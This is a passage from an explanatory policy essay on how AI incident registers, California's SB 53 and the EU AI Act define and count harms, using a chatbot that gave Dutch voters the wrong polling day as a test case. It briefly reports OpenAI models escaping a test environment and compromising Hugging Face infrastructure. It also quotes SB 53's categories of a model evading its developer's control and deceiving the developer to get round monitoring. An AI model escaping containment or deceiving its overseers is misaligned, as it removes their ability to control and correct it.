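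However, some harms with no physical effect are easy to verify. A voter who went to the polls on Sunday can describe the locked door, and officials can usually check that she did not vote on Thursday. Hannah's false belief also has no physical effect, but nobody can see it. A law could therefore cover some intangible harms and still be limited to harms that can be verified.

### The MIT tracker's 13 categories

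The AI Incident Database collects reports from experts and the public. The MIT AI Risk Initiative runs a tracker that uses a language model to classify the database's incidents. There were 1,600 incidents, according to the initiative's *How is AI harming us?*.

The tracker rates each incident on a five-level scale, from negligible to catastrophic, in each of 13 categories of harm. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*, ten of these are based on CSET's work, including physical harm, financial loss, and harm to privacy and democratic norms. The initiative added psychological harm, epistemic harm, and child sexual exploitation and abuse. The tracker can therefore record damage to people's knowledge as a separate harm, unlike the OECD's list.

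In *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, Mylius (2025) describes how his software produced the ratings. A language model first summarises the reports about an incident, lists the harms and classifies the type of risk. It then rates the severity of each harm in a separate step, using only structured information about the harms, because commentary in the original reports had led to mistakes. It also writes a short reason for each decision so that people can trace errors.

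An analysis of the tracker's data gives a rough idea of how often deception and overreliance on AI appear. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) sorts 1,498 incidents by kind of risk:

| Kind of risk | Incidents | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious actors | 567 | 38% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 314 | 21% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 243 | 16% |
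| Misinformation | 196 | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 112 | 7% |
| Human-computer interaction, including overreliance | 42 | 3% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 24 | 2% |

These counts don't measure psychological or epistemic harm, and the analysis used a version of the data with only the ten original harm categories. The 196 misinformation incidents also leave out much of the deception in the database. For example, a scammer imitating a relative's voice is classed as a malicious actor instead.

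The figure of 42 probably reflects what gets reported more than how often people rely too much on AI. Someone who slowly loses the ability to judge evidence has no single incident to report. The MIT group acknowledges that voluntary reporting biases its sample and that the tracker misses harms that build up across many events, such as job losses. It would also miss small harms that add up over millions of conversations.

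A rating of "negligible" can mean either that an incident caused no harm of that type or that nobody reported any. This ambiguity is a serious weakness when rating deception, which victims often cannot report.

Trends in the data are hard to interpret for similar reasons. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the share of incidents associated with fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025. Manipulation may have become more common, or people may have become more likely to report it.

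### Agreement between the software and people

In April 2025, Mylius estimated from spot checks that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's on a five-level scale. Disagreement was more common in categories that depend on the wording of the reports than in those with numbers, such as deaths or dollars. Epistemic harm is hard to express in numbers, so ratings of it are probably among the less reliable, although Mylius made his checks before the group added that category.

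The MIT group's pages differ on how well it has tested the software since then. On the page about harm categories, the group says the software agrees with the consensus of human experts about as much as two experts agree with each other, and promises an article. On the tracker's main page, the group warns that a systematic validation study is not yet complete. Even if the claim about agreement is right, its value depends on how well experts agree with each other. In Google DeepMind's research on manipulation, people often disagreed about difficult cases.

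Raters can disagree about physical harm too. In *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), three people decided which incidents belonged in a count of injuries from self-driving vehicles. Their agreement averaged 0.56, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement between the human raters and software classifying the same incidents was slightly higher, at 0.69. The paper warns that with so few raters this is only a sanity check and does not prove that the software is as good as a person.

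*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) analysed 1,331 incidents involving children and measured how well human coders agreed on 150 of them. The coders agreed fairly well on the category of harm (0.73) but less well on when to flag a worst-case risk (0.58). The two figures are different statistics, so the comparison is rough. Still, people plausibly find it easier to agree on what happened than on what might have happened. If so, a register of hazards will be less consistent than a register of incidents.

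None of this evidence concerns epistemic harm specifically. The tracker is useful for finding examples of such harm, but a 10% rise in reported cases in one year would be weak evidence that the harm had become more common.

### California's thresholds

California's SB 53, a law on the most powerful AI models, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Brookings, a research institute, estimates that the law covers five to eight companies.

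The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
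- without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user.

A company can find out whether an accident injured 51 people much more easily than whether it weakened a democracy. But the choice of number is political. The threshold was more than 100 people in an earlier California Assembly analysis of the bill, and legislators had halved it by the time of the Assembly's analysis of the September 2025 version. The law requires a state department to review every year how it defines the models and developers it covers, but not the figures of 50 people and $1 billion.

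Whether a harm meets the law's threshold depends on what counts as a "single incident" as well as on the figures. Suppose a model acting on its own swindled 100,000 people out of $11,000 each, for a total loss of $1.1 billion. The law covers theft by false pretences, but if a court treated each fraud as a separate incident, each would be far below the threshold.

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

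- Someone gains access to, alters or steals the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- The model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

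A developer must therefore report some deception even if it has hurt nobody, but only when the developer is the one deceived. This is probably because a model that hides its behaviour from its developer might go on to kill people. Deception matters here, as in safety engineering, because it could lead to physical harm.

The law will give outside researchers little detail about incidents. Individual reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the annual summaries the state must produce from January 2027 will leave out developers' names.

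### Serious incidents under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights. The Act has no threshold in deaths or dollars. The OECD modelled its definition on the Act's but added harm to communities.

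The part about fundamental rights lets the Act cover harms that SB 53 does not. The Act's text does not require a breach to be serious, but the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) counts only breaches that significantly interfere with people's rights on a large scale, such as a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender. The Commission argues that without this limit, authorities could receive a flood of reports that require no action.

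The Commission also counts a serious psychological disease as serious harm to health if it keeps someone from significant activities, including day-to-day functioning, so passing distress would not qualify.

*Article 73* of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it. The limit is 10 days if somebody died and two days if the incident disrupted critical infrastructure. The article was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. However, Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the EU has postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so Article 73 will probably have little effect before then.

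Article 55 of the Act separately covers developers of the most capable general-purpose models, including those behind the leading chatbots. They must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*).

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI reported the incident to the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required a report in this case but may not in future ones. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

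### The wrong polling day

The table applies each definition to the Dutch voters.

| Definition | Covers the event? | Requires a report? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OECD incident | Yes, as a violation of rights or harm to an election | No |
| CSET framework | Yes, as intangible harm to democratic norms | No |
| MIT tracker | Yes, if someone submits it to the AI Incident Database | No |
| SB 53 | No: nobody died or was injured, and nobody lost property | No |
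| AI Act, high-risk systems | Doubtful | No: a general chatbot is not a high-risk system |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Doubtful | Only if it is a serious incident |

The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems intended to influence how people vote, but a general-purpose chatbot is not intended for that. The company's best-known duty would therefore be the one for general-purpose models, which applies only if the event is a serious incident.

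The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects voting in European Parliament elections, so a regulator could plausibly call 3,000 lost votes a significant interference on a large scale. But the definition of a serious incident also requires the breach of an obligation, and no EU law specifically requires chatbots to get polling days right. The regulator might have to argue that the company failed in its general duty to assess and reduce its model's risks.

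The Commission's draft guidance lists the functioning of democratic institutions among the interests that a "widespread infringement" can harm, and gives companies two days to report such an infringement. This deadline applies only to events that already qualify as serious incidents, so it does not help the Dutch voters.

California's law would not apply even if a court ordered the Netherlands to repeat the vote at a cost of $200 million. The law's financial threshold is $1 billion, and the cost of an election is probably not a loss of property. The chatbot also did none of the three things the law lists.

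Only the company could easily find out how many people got the wrong answer, because it has the chat logs. The keepers of a register would have to rely on a news story about a few angry voters. Governments that could demand better information mostly do not ask for it.

A legislature could fix this by requiring companies to report how many users received wrong information about when, where or how to vote. It would not have to decide how much harm a lost vote does. Engineers can count the answers that election officials identify as wrong. The Commission's template for general-purpose models already states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which addresses a possible objection from companies that such a report would invite lawsuits.

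### Expert judgement in place of counts

Governments can ask experts about harms that nobody has counted or that have not happened yet. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. The survey had three rounds between September and November 2025.

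For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, according to how much harm they expected over five years. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or the collapse of democracy worldwide. If companies and governments took no extra precautions, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe from false or misleading information at 12.8%, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.9% to 18.1%. They ranked this risk fifth for average severity.

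No register could have produced this estimate, because registers only contain events that have already happened. But the top five risks all scored between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5, so their ranking means very little.

An average can also obscure what the experts expected, because a risk certain to reach level 3 has the same average as one equally likely to reach level 1 or level 5. The levels are unevenly spaced too. Level 3 covers up to 99 casualties, while level 4 extends to a million deaths. The estimated chance of catastrophe is therefore more useful than the average.

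The severity scale covers ten areas of harm, none of them psychological or epistemic, and this gap matters more for deception. The description of false information that the experts read does mention inaccurate beliefs and loss of autonomy. But an expert who thought a badly misinformed public was a harm in itself had to express it as deaths, dollars or damage to democracy, or leave it out.

This may have affected the ratings for overreliance on AI, which ranked 20th by severity but eighth when the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the experts may have cared about things the scale does not fully capture. But the two rankings also came from different groups, because only experts on a given risk rated its severity, while everyone could name it as a concern.

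The experts may also be too pessimistic. Many people study AI risks because they are worried about them, and this panel had no track record in forecasting. Saeri and colleagues cite research in which specialists gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters did, and they describe their own percentages as a summary of what experts believe, not as real-world frequencies.

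Ratings like these can reasonably guide which harms governments should start counting, and they make it harder to defend leaving false information out of the harms SB 53 covers. But they are too uncertain to decide when a company has broken the law. Repeating the survey would be more useful if the severity scale included psychological and epistemic harm, as the MIT tracker now does, because experts could then rate those harms directly.
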